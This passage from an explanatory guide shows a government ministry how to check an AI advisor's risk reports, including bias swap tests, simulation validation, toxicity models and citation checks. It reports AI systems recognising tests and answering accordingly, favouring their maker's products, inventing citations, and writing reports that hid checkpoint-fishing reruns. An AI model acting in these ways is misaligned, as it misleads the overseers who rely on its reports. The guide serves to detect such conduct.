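If the test finds no shift, the ministry should ask whether the test could have detected one. With the variation assumed above, the ministry needs about 21 runs per request for an 80 percent chance of detecting a shift by a factor of 1.5, and about 100 for a factor of 1.2, so five runs of each would prove very little. The advisor may also recognise the test. Højmark and colleagues show examples in which models, including GPT-5.5, treated a contrast between what users and graders wanted as a test and answered accordingly. A statement of the minister's hopes is less conspicuous in a covering letter, where it might appear in a real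 request, than on its own at the top of the prompt.

The swap test also can't detect a bias that affects all three requests equally, so an advisor that plays down every biological risk for every client would pass. The ministry can find out which version is closest to the truth by running the same swap on strains whose survival the laboratory has already measured.

When the test finds a shift, the simplest remedy is to remove the cue. An official who doesn't know the minister's preference can write the request in the neutral wording, without saying whom the report is for. Averaging the hopeful and hostile reports is unreliable because their biases may not cancel. In the example, the recommendations moved equally far in both directions, but the probability fell by a quarter when the ministry hoped to approve and rose by only a tenth when it hoped to refuse.

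### Rerunning until the answer suits

Even an unbiased advisor can give a biased report if the commissioner chooses among its answers. In the invented results above, 9 of the 20 neutral reports recommended approval without a buffer strip. An official who wants that recommendation and asks five times has a 95 percent chance of getting it at least once (1 − 0.55⁵), and can then file that report and delete the others. The same selection can lower a probability estimate. If the neutral answers vary around 0.2 percent by a factor of 1.6, the lowest of 20 will typically be about 0.08 percent.

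Commissioners could always look for a consultant who would give them the answer they wanted, but this took time and money, and the consultants might tell others. Doing the same with AI is faster and cheaper. Each analysis in Miao and colleagues' study took about 15 minutes and cost $1.68, so 20 would cost about $34.

*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) points out that a researcher can pick the combination of model and prompt that gives the wanted result, and that a reader who runs the same combination may well get a similar result. Repeating the analysis therefore doesn't reveal that the combination was picked for its result. Making the official write down the prompt in advance doesn't help enough either, since they can try many prompts first. The paper's remedy is to register the analysis for the next model, which nobody has been able to try. A ministry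 with a few months to spare could do this by fixing its dossier and prompt now and running them on the advisor's next version.

If a ministry has less time, someone outside the team that wants the trial can set the number of runs, keep all the reports and publish the median with the full range. The company behind the product-testing agent now audits finished sessions for signs that someone searched for a preferred result, such as exclusions added after seeing the results. The ministry could audit its logs in the same way, provided that officials can't run the same dossier on a private account.

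Miao and colleagues propose a measure for checking a report after it arrives. Their *m-value* is the probability that another reasonable analysis of the same data would give a result at least as extreme as the reported one. They estimate it by having AI agents run many such analyses. If only one of 20 fresh runs gives a chance of persistence as low as the 0.08 percent in the official's report, the m-value is about 0.05. A low value doesn't prove that anyone cheated, since some honest analyses will also give extreme results. When they applied the measure to the human immigration study, 13.5 percent of the analyses fell in the most extreme 5 percent of reasonable results, more than would be expected if nobody had selected analyses for their results.

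### When the advisor's maker has a stake

If the government asks the ministry's advisor whether to license the training of large AI models, the company that makes the advisor has an interest in the answer, because it could affect the company's costs, competitors and right to release products. The company presumably has no such interest in the advisor's answers about soil bacteria.

Bias could enter in several ways. The developer might instruct the model to avoid certain conclusions. Employees who write the training guidelines might share the company's view of regulation without meaning to promote it. Or the model might favour familiar things, including its maker's products and its own writing. The first possibility is plausible, because Anthropic for a time made Claude Fable 5 less helpful with frontier AI development without telling users. That was a safety measure, not lobbying, but it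 shows that a developer can weaken advice on a chosen subject without the commissioner being able to tell.

There is some evidence of favouritism in narrower tasks. *The Quiet Bundling* describes coding agents that prioritise their own company's models, and its experiments used Claude Opus 4.6 in Anthropic's Claude Code and GPT-5.3 in OpenAI's Codex. An agent may choose its maker's software component for an innocent reason, for example because its training covered that product best. Balani and Panda cite a 2023 finding by Zheng and colleagues that models used as judges tend to favour their own output. Neither finding shows that a model will give a government slanted advice on regulation, and the mixed results on stated beliefs are a reason not to assume it.

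A preference for AI-written text would also matter when the technology being assessed isn't AI. If the applicant used the advisor's model to write the dossier and the neighbours wrote their objections themselves, the advisor might give the dossier too much weight. The ministry can have a person and a model each write both sides' cases from the same facts, then check whether the advisor's conclusion depends on who wrote each case.

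#### Swapping the company

To test for favouritism toward the developer, officials can write a report of an invented AI accident and change only the name of the company responsible. An invented accident is better than a real one, because the model can't have read about it. A difference between two companies isn't proof of bias, however, since one may really have a better safety record. The ministry should therefore put the same reports to advisors from both companies. Here are invented ratings of how serious the accident was, from 0 to 100, averaged over repeated runs:

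| | Accident at company A | Accident at company B |
|---|---|---|
| Company A's advisor | 52 | 60 |
| Company B's advisor | 58 | 54 |

Company A's advisor rates its own maker's accident 8 points lower than the competitor's, and company B's advisor does the same by 4 points. The average of the two gaps, 6 points, is the estimate of favouritism. A real difference between the companies' reputations would widen one gap and narrow the other, so it cancels out of the average. As in the swap test, the ministry has to compare the 6 points with the variation between runs. It should also check for the opposite bias, because an advisor that recognises the test may judge its maker too harshly.

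#### Swapping the technology

Both companies may want light regulation of AI, and comparing them can't reveal a bias they share. To test for a shared bias, the ministry has to change which technology is being assessed. It writes a dossier on an unnamed technology, giving the chance of accidents, the damage they would do, the number of firms and the cost of complying with a licence. Keeping the figures the same, it then runs the dossier 20 times with each of three names for the technology: a code name, "large AI models" and "engineered microbes".

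Suppose the advisor recommends a licence in 15 runs with the code name, 16 with microbes and 6 with AI (invented results). The word "AI" has changed the advice, and officials need to read the reports to find out why. The advisor might have brought in a relevant fact that the dossier omitted, for example that anyone can copy a model's files across a border, which makes a licence harder to enforce. Officials can check this, add it to the dossier and run the test again. If the advisor instead calls the same €20 million compliance cost "modest" for microbes and "prohibitive" for AI, it is applying a double standard. The ministry can still use it to collect arguments about AI licensing, but people should weigh them.

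## Judging simulations that cannot be compared with outcomes

Nobody has measured how well a buffer strip contains the ministry's bacterium, so the AI advisor wrote a small simulation to estimate it. The simulation starts just after a storm has washed living cells out of the plot. It calculates how far downhill a soil test would still find the strain six months later. With the advisor's settings the answer is 25 metres, and the report recommends a 100-metre strip as more than enough. (All numbers in the bacterium case are invented.)

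The ministry cannot compare this result with an outcome before it decides. It can still ask whether the code solves its equations correctly, whether the equations describe the world, and how uncertain the result is. These questions need separate answers because a simulation can do well on one and fail badly on another.

### Code, equations and uncertainty

Engineers call checking a simulation's code *verification*. The advisor's simulation assumes that 10 percent of the cells survive every two months, so 0.1 percent should be alive after six. Suppose the program moves forward ten days at a time and applies the death rate at the start of each step to the whole step, although fewer cells are left to die each day. It then calculates that 0.016 percent survive, about a sixth of the correct number, and predicts a spread of 7 metres instead of 25. The ministry's definition of persistence counts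 only soil more than 10 metres from the plot, so the coarse time step would make the risk seem to disappear. With one-day steps, the final number is only 13 percent too low. A tester can find such errors by running a case with an exact answer and by shortening the steps until the result stops changing.

A program without bugs can still solve the wrong equations, and no check of the code would reveal the error. *Validation* means gathering evidence that a model is accurate enough for its context of use. For example, bacteria may die quickly at first and then survive in small pores in the soil. If the strain stopped dying after two months, 10 percent of the cells would be alive at six months instead of 0.1 percent, and the predicted spread would be 71 metres.

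A simulation may also use the right equations with doubtful numbers. If the advisor took its 10 percent survival rate from a clay soil and the trial site is sandy, the report should show the spread across the full range of plausible survival rates.

The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) covers these questions in V&V 40, the 2018 standard for computer models of medical devices that FDA drew on for its AI scheme. V&V 40 separates checks on the code from checks on each calculation, such as the one on time steps. Modelers then assess how well the results match measurements and how relevant those measurements are to the intended use. For example, a model of a hip implant may match every laboratory test and still be untested for heavier patients. The standard suits devices that an engineer can put on a test bench, which the ministry can't do with a region's soils.

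### What a match with the data can show

*Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences* (Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz, 1994) argues that nobody can prove a model of a natural system true. Proof is possible only in a closed system, such as a piece of mathematics, where every component is known to be correct. Soil, groundwater and climate are open systems. Modellers never have complete measurements of them, they must average over fine detail, and the measurements rest on assumptions.

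A model can match observations and still be wrong. A different model could produce the same results, and two errors can cancel each other out. A mismatch does show that something is wrong, but often not which assumption caused it.

The bacterium simulation has this weakness. The advisor assumed that the number of escaped cells reaching x metres from the plot's edge is e^(−x/10) times the number at the edge. A soil scientist might prefer 1/(1 + x/30)⁴, which lets a few cells travel much further.

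| Distance from the plot | Advisor's formula | Soil scientist's formula |
|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 37% | 32% |
| 20 m | 14% | 13% |
| 30 m | 5.0% | 6.3% |
| 100 m | 0.0045% | 0.28% |

Up to 30 metres, the formulas differ by about a quarter at most, and counts of soil bacteria are usually too imprecise to show a difference that small. At 100 metres, where the ministry wants its strip to end, the formulas differ by a factor of more than 60. The ministry would therefore learn almost nothing about the strip from a report of an excellent fit to samples taken within 30 metres, even if the report were true.

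Modellers also produce some of the match by adjusting uncertain inputs until the results agree with the data. As a safeguard, they often adjust the model on half of the data and test it on the other half. Oreskes and colleagues note that the model usually fits the second half poorly and the modellers adjust it again, so the test becomes part of the adjustment. They cite a review of five studies that re-examined groundwater models years later. None of the models had predicted accurately, either because the modellers had misunderstood the system or because conditions had changed.

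Such models can only be partially confirmed. Each match makes it more likely that a model is sound, and varied matches help more than repeated ones. The paper recommends plain descriptions of performance, such as "good" or "poor", over the word "validated", which encourages people to look for a positive result.

### Good enough for a stated purpose

Ecologists have argued for decades about whether models can be validated. *Testing ecological models* (Rykiel, 1996) lists some authors who consider validation essential, others who consider it impossible, and others who think a model can only be shown to be wrong. The dispute is partly about what "validation" means. It is impossible if it means proving that a model is true, but few people who commission models need such proof.

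Many modellers and philosophers argue that a model should be judged by whether it is adequate for a particular purpose, given who will use it and how. They reject truth as the test because everyone knows that models simplify. Climate scientists have taken this approach with their latest generation of models. *When is a model inadequate for a purpose?* (2022) describes how they gave some models less weight, or none, when estimating future warming, but still used them to estimate some other variables.

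This means the same simulation can be adequate for one of the ministry's uses and useless for another. If cells move toward the stream in every reasonable version of it, it is good enough for deciding where to take soil samples. Choosing the width of the strip requires the simulation to be accurate at 100 metres, and there is no evidence yet that it is. The simulation can't support the 0.2 percent chance of persistence, because it begins with cells that have already escaped.

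One weakness of the reply is that somebody has to decide what counts as adequate. Oreskes and colleagues object that a model can be adequate for showing compliance with a regulation that is itself too lax. They also cite *Ohio v. EPA*, in which an American appeals court faulted the government for relying on a model of power-plant emissions without trying to determine how reliable it was. Before it sees the results, the ministry should therefore write down what the model is for and how accurate it must be, and it should keep evidence that it tested for both.

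### Predicting toxicity from chemical structure

Toxicologists have long used models in place of missing measurements. A *quantitative structure–activity relationship* (QSAR) predicts a substance's effects from its structure. The modeller describes each tested molecule with numbers called descriptors, such as its weight, its fat solubility, and whether it contains certain groups of atoms. A statistical method then finds a formula that links the descriptors to the measured effects, and the user applies it to an untested substance. A simple formula might predict that a substance becomes seven times as toxic to fish with every tenfold rise in fat solubility (an invented figure). That could work for ordinary solvents, but it would badly underestimate the toxicity of a substance that also reacts with proteins.

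The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries, agreed on what regulators should know about such a model. OECD's *Principles for the Validation, for Regulatory Purposes, of (Quantitative) Structure-Activity Relationship Models* (2004) ask for five things:

1. A defined endpoint, meaning the exact effect that the model predicts and the kind of experiment that measures it.
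2. An unambiguous algorithm, so that other people can reproduce the predictions.
3. A defined applicability domain.
4. Measures of how well the model fits its own data, how stable it is, and how well it predicts substances that its developers did not use.
5. A mechanistic interpretation, if possible, that links the descriptors to a biological cause.

A language model that estimates a chemical's toxicity from general knowledge fails at least the second and third, because an assessor can neither retrace how it reached the estimate nor find out which chemicals its estimates are valid for. The estimate may still be close to the truth.

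Two decades of use showed that a good model can still give a bad prediction. OECD's *(Q)SAR Assessment Framework* (2023) therefore adds four conditions for each prediction. The input must be correct, the substance must lie within the model's applicability domain, the prediction must be reliable, and the result must suit the regulatory purpose. The framework also warns that it is easy to misread the results of models that search a molecule for harmful fragments. If a model finds none, the molecule may be safe, or it may contain a fragment that the model's developers had no data on.

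Developers can usually raise a model's score by narrowing its applicability domain, so a commissioner needs to know both the score and the domain. The experts who drafted the framework also found no scientific consensus on how to measure a model's accuracy on new substances. Regulators seldom rely on a prediction alone. According to *Guidance on the use of QSAR models to predict genotoxicity*, from the British advisory committee COM, assessors generally weigh predictions of genetic damage together with experimental data.

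### Why nanomaterials are harder

A modeller can write down a single structure for a simple chemical, but a nanomaterial is a collection of particles of different sizes and shapes, often coated, that changes with time and surroundings. *A review on the structural characterization of nanomaterials for nano-QSAR models* dates the first QSAR for nanomaterials to 2009 and attributes slow progress to scarce data and the difficulty of describing nanomaterials' structure.

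A particle's size affects how it enters cells and how fast it sinks onto them. Its coating determines which proteins stick to its surface, and this protein layer can change its effective size and charge, so the same particle may behave differently in two laboratories' culture liquids. Ageing also changes the surface. Particles clump and settle, so the dose that reaches the cells differs from the dose in the flask. *New approach methodologies in nanomedicine* warns that, because studies report these details inconsistently, models often learn patterns specific to particular laboratories instead of the biology.

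A model can predict poorly when it is tested on studies it was not trained on. *Study-Grouped Predictive Toxicology of In Vitro Polystyrene Micro- and Nanoplastic Cytotoxicity* (Özkan Vardar and Vardar, 2026) used 1,701 measurements from 82 studies to model how polystyrene particles affect mammalian cells, and always tested the model on studies left out of its training. The model's R², the share of the variation that its predictions account for, was 0.28 for individual measurements and less than 0.10 for study averages. A perfect model scores 1, and one that always predicts the average scores 0. The typical error was 15.4 percentage points of cell viability, compared with 17.2 for always guessing the median.

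When the researchers restricted the data to particles of 100 nanometres or less, R² for individual measurements rose to 0.45, probably because of which studies remained in the smaller dataset. They then trained one model on all sizes and another on small particles only, and tested both on the same 447 measurements. The all-sizes model scored 0.29 and the small-particle model 0.27. A commissioner who reads that a specialised model is more accurate should ask whether the general model was tested on the same data.

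*Predicting nanoparticle tumor delivery efficiency using explainable machine learning* (Karim, Syarif and Jeong, 2026) reports similar trouble predicting the share of an injected dose that reaches a tumour. On nanoparticles absent from the training data, the best R² was 0.09 in the main test and averaged 0.23 in a second one. On publications absent from the training data, it fell to between −0.16 and −0.45, worse than guessing the average. One combined model's average error rose from 1.7 to 2.6 percent of the injected dose for particles with a core material absent from its training data. The software still produced a number for these materials, with no error message.

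More data may help, and language models can now collect it. In *Automated Large-Scale Extraction of Nanotoxicity Data from the Literature*, Park, Ha and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5.4 to extract 16,786 records on metal oxide particles from 465 articles. On a benchmark of 15 papers, the model scored 96 out of 100 on average for correct and complete extraction, but 87 for the toxicity results, which often appear only as points on a graph. The three other language models tested scored 47 to 78 on those results.

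Models trained on these records classified particles as toxic or non-toxic with 91 to 94 percent accuracy. But Park and colleagues split the records at random, so measurements from one article could appear in both the training and test data. Most records were also of non-toxic particles, which makes high accuracy easier to reach. These figures don't contradict the poor results on unseen studies, because this test was easier.

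Some results on new materials are better. In *Curriculum-guided multimodal representation learning enables generalizable prediction of nanomaterial-protein interactions*, Yu, Dawson and colleagues (2025) report an average across five measures of accuracy that stayed above 0.75 even on held-out nanomaterials. Predicting whether a protein sticks to a particle may be easier than predicting harm, though. *Autonomous Nanomedicine* describes a study in which a model predicted very well which proteins would be in the layer around a particle, but predicted their amounts much less well. Of the six studies in that comparison, four had no independent test, and none had predicted results for particles that were then made and measured.

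### Simulated societies

A policy's effects depend on what people do, so some modellers now have language models play citizens, firms or governments. The modeller gives each simulated participant a profile, describes the situation and asks what they would do. In the next round, their answers become part of the situation described to the others. The ministry might use such a simulation to see whether farmers would leave a buffer strip unploughed when ploughing it would earn them money.

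Averages from these simulations often resemble human averages. *Enhancing LLMs with Cognitive-Affective Personality Inference for Simulating Human Social-Psychological Behavior* (2026) summarises large replication studies in which the simulated effects of an experimental treatment corresponded closely to those in people. It also cites validation studies in which simulated groups varied too little, effects were the wrong size, and differences between subgroups disappeared.

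The missing variation matters a great deal when a few people can do the damage. As an invented example, suppose that farmers' willingness to respect the strip is normally distributed, with an average of 70 on a scale of 100 and a standard deviation of 20, and that those below 30 plough it up. About 23 out of 1,000 farmers will do so. In a simulation with the same average but a standard deviation of 8, the chance for each farmer would be less than one in a million. The simulation would match the average in a survey but would almost certainly include none of the farmers the ministry needs to worry about.

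Results also depend on choices unrelated to the policy. *Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation* (2026) scored simulated participants on how well they reproduced human findings. Rewording the instructions without changing their content moved the score by up to 13.3 percentage points. Changing the design of the simulated participants had a larger effect in all four comparisons of model and study, moving the score by up to 24.4 points.

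*Bias Cascade* (2026) reports that how well simulations reproduced human effects depended on the model and the wording of the prompt, but not on the number of simulated people or the amount of background information. A simulation with a million farmers is therefore no more convincing than one with a thousand if all of them run on the same model. A larger population reduces random noise but repeats the model's errors, and the paper argues that interaction between the simulated people makes those errors grow.

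Another result seems to conflict with this. *Understanding Reliability in LLM-based Human Behavior Simulation* (2026) found that fuller profiles of individuals improved predictions of their answers in an international survey, though each addition helped less than the one before. The results probably differ because the tasks differ. Knowing more about a farmer helps a model guess what that farmer thinks today, but a policy simulation has to predict how the farmer will respond to a change.

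The word "validated" can also cover very different amounts of work. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) lists how researchers checked their simulations. In some cases they compared the results qualitatively with human results, and in another they compared average willingness to pay and the response to price changes with survey data. For simulated farmers, the ministry should ask whether the simulation matches the whole distribution of real farmers' responses and the change that a real policy caused. When language models play states in a crisis, there may be only a handful of comparable events, and the training data probably include how those events ended.

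The title of *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) states a reasonable rule for ministries too. If a simulation ranks policies the same way across several models and many wordings, it can at least suggest which policy to try first in a real pilot. A simulation whose ranking changes with the wording can still suggest ways a policy might fail, much as brainstorming would.

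### When an AI system builds the whole simulation

In a conventional project, an ecologist chooses the assumptions, a programmer writes the code, and an analyst interprets the results. They can misunderstand one another, but they also catch each other's mistakes. For example, the programmer may ask why the soil is always dry. If one AI system does all three jobs, a single mistake can affect the assumptions, the code and the conclusion without creating any inconsistency between them.

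Automatic tests may not reveal the mistake either if the same system writes both the program and the tests. An advisor that wrongly assumes 10 percent of the cells survive six months, instead of two, will build that error into both. It can then truthfully report that the code passed all its tests.

A simulation can also drift toward a stated belief, as Miao and colleagues found in statistical analyses. The advisor could have picked its formula for how far cells travel because it is common in textbooks, because it fitted the samples, or because it kept the strain within the strip. The finished code looks the same in each case. Oreskes and colleagues advise scientists to be suspicious when they are asked to validate a predetermined result with a model, but an AI system can't be relied on to object.

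The ministry can restore some of the separation. It can ask the advisor for a table of every assumption, with its value, source and plausible range, and have an ecologist approve the table before anyone runs the program. An ecologist is much more likely to object to "a tenth of cells survive every two months, indefinitely" when it appears in a table than when it has to be found in 2,000 lines of code. Someone else can calculate one simple case by hand and compare it with the output. The program should save every run, including the abandoned ones, and the ministry should get the raw results as well as the advisor's summary.

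### Checks that need no outcome

The quickest check is to run cases with known answers. If no cells survive, the simulation should show none after six months. Without rain, none should wash downhill. The number of cells deposited along the slope can't exceed the number that left the plot, and a wider strip should never increase the number of cells beyond it. These tests take minutes and catch gross errors, but both formulas for how far cells travel would pass all of them.

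Next, the ministry can test the simulation on past cases. It enters the slope, soil and rainfall of an older trial with a related strain, withholds the soil samples, and then compares them with the prediction. The advisor must not have adjusted the simulation to that trial. The trial must also include the conditions that matter, because ten correct predictions for dry summers would be little evidence that the simulation is right about a storm.

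If the modeller needs most of the old trials to set the inputs, the test should hold out whole classes of case, such as every trial from one region or every trial on sandy soil. *Data splitting to avoid information leakage with DataSAIL* describes software that does something similar for molecules by keeping close relatives of the training molecules out of the test data. According to the paper, if a model consistently scores better on a random split than on a split by similarity, the random-split score partly reflects resemblance between the training and test cases.

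#### Changing the survival rate

Varying the assumptions shows which of them the conclusion depends on. In the advisor's simulation, soil at the edge of the plot receives 1.25 million living cells per gram, and a soil test can detect 100 per gram. If 10 percent survive each two-month period, 1,250 per gram remain at the edge after six months. If 20 percent survive, 10,000 remain, because doubling the survival rate in each of three periods multiplies the result by eight. The test would then detect the strain as far away as soil that receives 1 percent as many cells as the edge. That distance is 46 metres in the advisor's formula and 65 metres in the soil scientist's.

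| Survival over two months | Spread, advisor's formula | Spread, soil scientist's formula |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 25 m | 26 m |
| 20% | 46 m | 65 m |
| 40% | 67 m | 130 m |

At the advisor's survival rate of 10 percent, the two formulas agree almost exactly, so an official who compared them only at that rate would feel reassured. At 40 percent, one formula predicts that the strain stays well within the 100-metre strip, and the other predicts that it crosses the strip. A rate of 40 percent is plausible, since survival rates for related strains in the ministry's earlier test ranged from 9 to 51 percent.

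Changing one assumption at a time can also hide a danger. Suppose a wetter year doubles the distance that cells travel, so that the advisor's formula becomes e^(−x/20). With 10 percent survival, the spread is then 51 metres. With 40 percent survival and the original formula, it is 67 metres. Both are within the strip. But wet soil also keeps cells alive, and with both changes the spread is 134 metres. The ministry should therefore change all the assumptions that the weather would affect at the same time.

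#### Comparing independent models

The two formulas are a small example of comparing independently built models. Agreement between models is evidence that they are right only if their builders made their own choices. Two simulations from the same AI system, or from two teams that used the same survival data, may share an important error.

When models disagree, the true value can lie outside the range of their results, so that range isn't a confidence interval. Averaging the results can be worse. For 40 percent survival, the average of the two predictions is about 98 metres, which would put the strain just inside the strip even though neither model predicts that distance. It is more useful to find a measurement for which the models predict different results. The advisor's formula predicts about 57 living cells per gram of soil at 100 metres just after the storm, and the soil scientist's predicts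 about 3,500. The soil test can detect the second concentration but not the first, so samples taken 100 metres downhill after heavy rain, at an existing trial of a related strain, would help to decide between the models.

Until someone takes those samples, the ministry could ask for a wider strip. A width of 150 metres would contain the strain in every case in the table. But if 20 percent of the cells survived the first two months and none died after that, the strip would be too narrow, because the soil scientist's formula gives a spread of 182 metres.

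## Having experts check the sources and the reasoning

The advisor's report gives a reference for the 10 percent survival rate in its simulation. (All numbers in the bacterium case are invented.) No test of the simulation would show whether that reference is sound, so a person has to look it up. For this and every other claim that matters, an expert checks four things, in this order:

1. The source exists.
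2. It says what the report claims.
3. The report leaves out nothing that would change the decision.
4. The conclusion follows from the evidence.

Checking that the sources exist before checking the reasoning saves work. A clerk can search for a title in two minutes, while noticing a missing study takes a specialist such as a soil ecologist. This order also keeps anyone from spending a day on the logic of an argument when half its evidence doesn't exist.

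Experts could find a problem with the survival rate at any step. The AI may have invented the study. The study may be real but describe sterilised soil, where the bacteria had no competitors. It may support the figure, but the report may leave out three other studies that found 40 percent. Or the report may include every relevant study but draw a conclusion about a wet year when all the studies were done in dry ones.

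### Studies that do not exist

Language models sometimes produce false statements in the same confident style as true ones, which researchers call *hallucination*. They can easily invent a reference by combining a plausible title with the names of a real author and a real journal.

In July 2025, weeks after the FDA launched its chatbot Elsa, CNN spoke to six current and former employees of the agency. According to Gizmodo's *FDA’s New Drug Approval AI Is Generating Fake Studies*, three described Elsa as helpful for tasks such as meeting notes and summaries, and three said that it made up studies. Engadget's *FDA employees say the agency's Elsa generative AI hallucinates entire studies* (2025) quotes one of them: "Anything that you don't have time to double-check is unreliable." NBC Palm Springs (2025) adds that Elsa could not open many of the documents that reviewers need to judge a drug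 or device.

The FDA's commissioner replied that he had not heard those specific concerns and that staff did not have to use Elsa. The health department told Engadget that CNN had taken information out of context and relied on people who had never used the current version. But the FDA's head of AI acknowledged the problem and compared Elsa with other language models, according to The Decoder's *FDA is using an AI system that staff say frequently invents*. Neither side gave an error rate, so these accounts show that Elsa invented studies but not how often.

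In May 2026 FDA released a redesigned Elsa to all its staff. Employees no longer have to collect documents and paste them in, because Elsa now searches the agency's combined data directly. MeriTalk's *FDA Rolls Out Latest Version of Elsa AI and a Data Platform* also lists secure web search and better search of large document collections. This deals with the missing documents, and Elsa should be less likely to invent a study when it has found a real one. But Hogan Lovells found it unclear how often the new version invents citations. Athni (2026), in *US Food and Drug Administration Shifts to AI-Enhanced Regulatory Review*, warns that one retrieval error can now spread through a whole review, and that the agency may lack the staff to catch it. The health department dismissed about 3,500 FDA employees in April 2025 and began rehiring some of them the next month.

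False references have also appeared in published reports. Vice's *The FDA’s AI Is Busy Approving Drugs and Hallucinating Fake Studies* mentions several from American health agencies. In May 2025 the White House corrected a report on children's health after journalists found that it cited non-existent studies. That October the consultancy Deloitte agreed to repay part of its fee for a report to the Australian government. Deloitte had written the report partly with a language model, and it contained references to non-existent works and an invented quotation from a court judgment. A legal academic noticed the errors because the report credited a colleague of his with a book he had never heard of.

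Deloitte corrected the false references in its report but kept the recommendations, which should worry a commissioner more than the false references themselves. If the recommendations didn't change when the references were removed, they never depended on those references, and the reader still has to find out what they were based on.

To check that a source exists, someone should look it up in a library catalogue or on the journal's site and compare the authors, title and year. Asking the same AI system whether the reference is real does not confirm that it exists.

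### Real sources with wrong details

A study using Romanian law proposals shows how well-structured text can hide false details. In *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?*, Lucau and Voicu (2026) gave six language models descriptions of 15 proposals and asked them to write the official statement of reasons for each. Each model did this five times per proposal, producing 450 texts in total. Another language model then compared the texts with the real statements and scored them out of 5.

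Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 4.45 for covering the right arguments but only 4.09 for getting the facts right, the widest gap of the six. Its arguments were of the right kind but contained made-up article numbers, wrong dates and invented references to institutions. Lucau and Voicu call this a "competence trap". The text has the structure and vocabulary of expert work, so a busy reader stops checking, and spotting the errors takes knowledge of the field.

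The models did best on laws that follow a template, such as those that carry out an EU directive (4.53 on average), and worst on unusual ones, such as a proposal to set aside money for a particular religious institution (3.93). Assessing an engineered strain with a new host plant is more like the unusual laws. The scores deserve little weight, though, because the AI judge never gave one below 3 and tended to prefer longer texts. The models also had to guess the reasons without seeing them, which makes them more likely to invent things, while an advisor with a full dossier has less to guess.

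Requiring a citation for every statement helps, but it doesn't prevent misreadings. Nuclear News' *The DOE’s plan for AI in NRC licensing* (2026) describes a demonstration for the US Department of Energy in which a tool from the company Everstar wrote a 208-page chapter of a reactor licence application in about a day. The department says a team would need four to six weeks. Experts had written instructions that made the tool cite its sources throughout, but it still had trouble telling a safety limit from a normal operating range.

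A clerk would not catch that mistake, because the cited document exists and may well contain the number. An expert has to read the surrounding sentences to see that the number means something else. The only expert whose verdict the department passed on called the chapter "consistent with what would be expected of a Revision 0 document". A Revision 0 document is a first draft, but a minister could easily mistake the verdict for approval.

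### How many citations to check

Few ministries can check everything in a long report, so they check a sample. If 5 percent of the citations are false, the chance that n random checks miss all of them is 0.95ⁿ. With 59 checks that chance is 4.8 percent, which leaves a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. If the report has only 200 citations, 51 checks are enough, because no citation is checked twice.

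Rarer errors take many more checks:

| Share of citations that are false | Chance that 59 checks find one | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99.8% | 29 |
| 5% | 95% | 59 |
| 2% | 70% | 149 |
| 1% | 45% | 299 |

Suppose the ministry checks 59 of its report's 200 citations and finds nothing wrong. At the usual 95 percent confidence, the other 141 could still include up to eight false ones, and the citation for the survival rate could be one of them. The ministry should check every citation that the decision depends on, perhaps a dozen, and a sample of the rest.

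The calculation also depends on the checker recognising every false citation they check. This is reasonable if the cited study was invented, but checkers are more likely to miss a misreading of a real study. If the checker recognises only half of the false citations, the chance of finding one in 59 checks drops from 95 to 78 percent.

Someone other than the report's producer should use random numbers to choose which claims to check. Sampling entries from the reference list instead could miss errors, since a report may cite one real study ten times and misquote it once. Errors may also cluster, so if a weaker model answered the questions about toxins, as can happen when a safety filter is triggered, those answers should be sampled separately.

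With one false citation among the 59, the true share could be as high as 8 percent. If a cited study turns out to be invented, the experts should check every citation, because whatever was supposed to keep invented studies out of the report has failed.

### What the report leaves out

Checking a sample of citations cannot reveal missing studies. An expert can expose an invented reference with one search, but to find an omission, the expert must already know what research should be there or go and look for it. No number of searches can prove that nothing is missing. Omissions are also easier to defend, because the report's producer can argue that a missing study was not relevant enough to include.

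A report can mislead in this way even if every sentence in it is true. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports an example from the research group Epoch AI, which asked two leading models to invent a better method for training AI. Each model had 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips, and the benchmark was a recent method by human researchers that neither model had seen.

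GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35 percent of the human method's gain on a generous reading. Its method slowed training, and the figure fell to 15 percent when Owen and Bye compared results at similar training times and counted only legitimate improvements. Claude Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both models had repeated nearly identical training runs, which makes it more likely that one will score well by luck. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the trained model).

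The write-ups gave a different impression. Fable 5's mentioned the reruns only in passing and only for some of the measurements, and Sol's did not mention them. Both explained at length methods that did little, and barely acknowledged the earlier work behind them. Owen and Bye concluded that the write-ups "weren't directly untrue" but left out that the methods were unhelpful, already known or both. They could tell because they had the models' transcripts. A reader with only the write-ups would have struggled to find fault with them.

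This was one task in AI research, and the models had a target to meet, so it doesn't show how often an AI advisor would leave something similar out of a risk report. But it is a good reason to demand the records of the work along with the report. For the bacterium, those records would include every search the advisor ran, the studies it found and rejected, its reasons for rejecting them, and the calculations it abandoned.

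An ecologist can also help roughly measure omissions by listing the important studies before anyone opens the report. If the report includes seven of ten listed studies, it probably covers about 70 percent of what such an expert considers important. Which studies are missing may matter more than how many. Suppose three of the ten studies found that the bacteria survived for years, and the report omits exactly those three. If it had dropped three of the ten at random, the chance of omitting those three would be 1 in 120.

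An expert may miss the same sources the advisor missed. The ecologist and the advisor are both likely to know the famous papers, but both may have missed a thesis in another language. A librarian who runs a new search with different terms has a better chance of finding it.

### Whether the conclusion follows

For the last check, the expert rewrites the report's argument as a list of steps and marks each one as a finding with a source, a calculation, an assumption or a value judgement. Here is the advisor's case that the strain will die out:

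1. In 18 of 20 field studies, related strains died out within a year.
2. The engineered strain will behave like those strains.
3. It will therefore probably die out within a year.

The first step has 20 real citations, but the second, on which the conclusion depends entirely, has none. The developers built this strain to live on wheat, so the wheat may keep it alive after the related strains would have starved. The report may put both steps in one sentence, with all the citations at the end.

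The expert can also repeat on paper the test of removing evidence from the advisor's file, by crossing out each finding in turn and asking whether the conclusion should change.

### An AI-drafted safety chapter at Idaho

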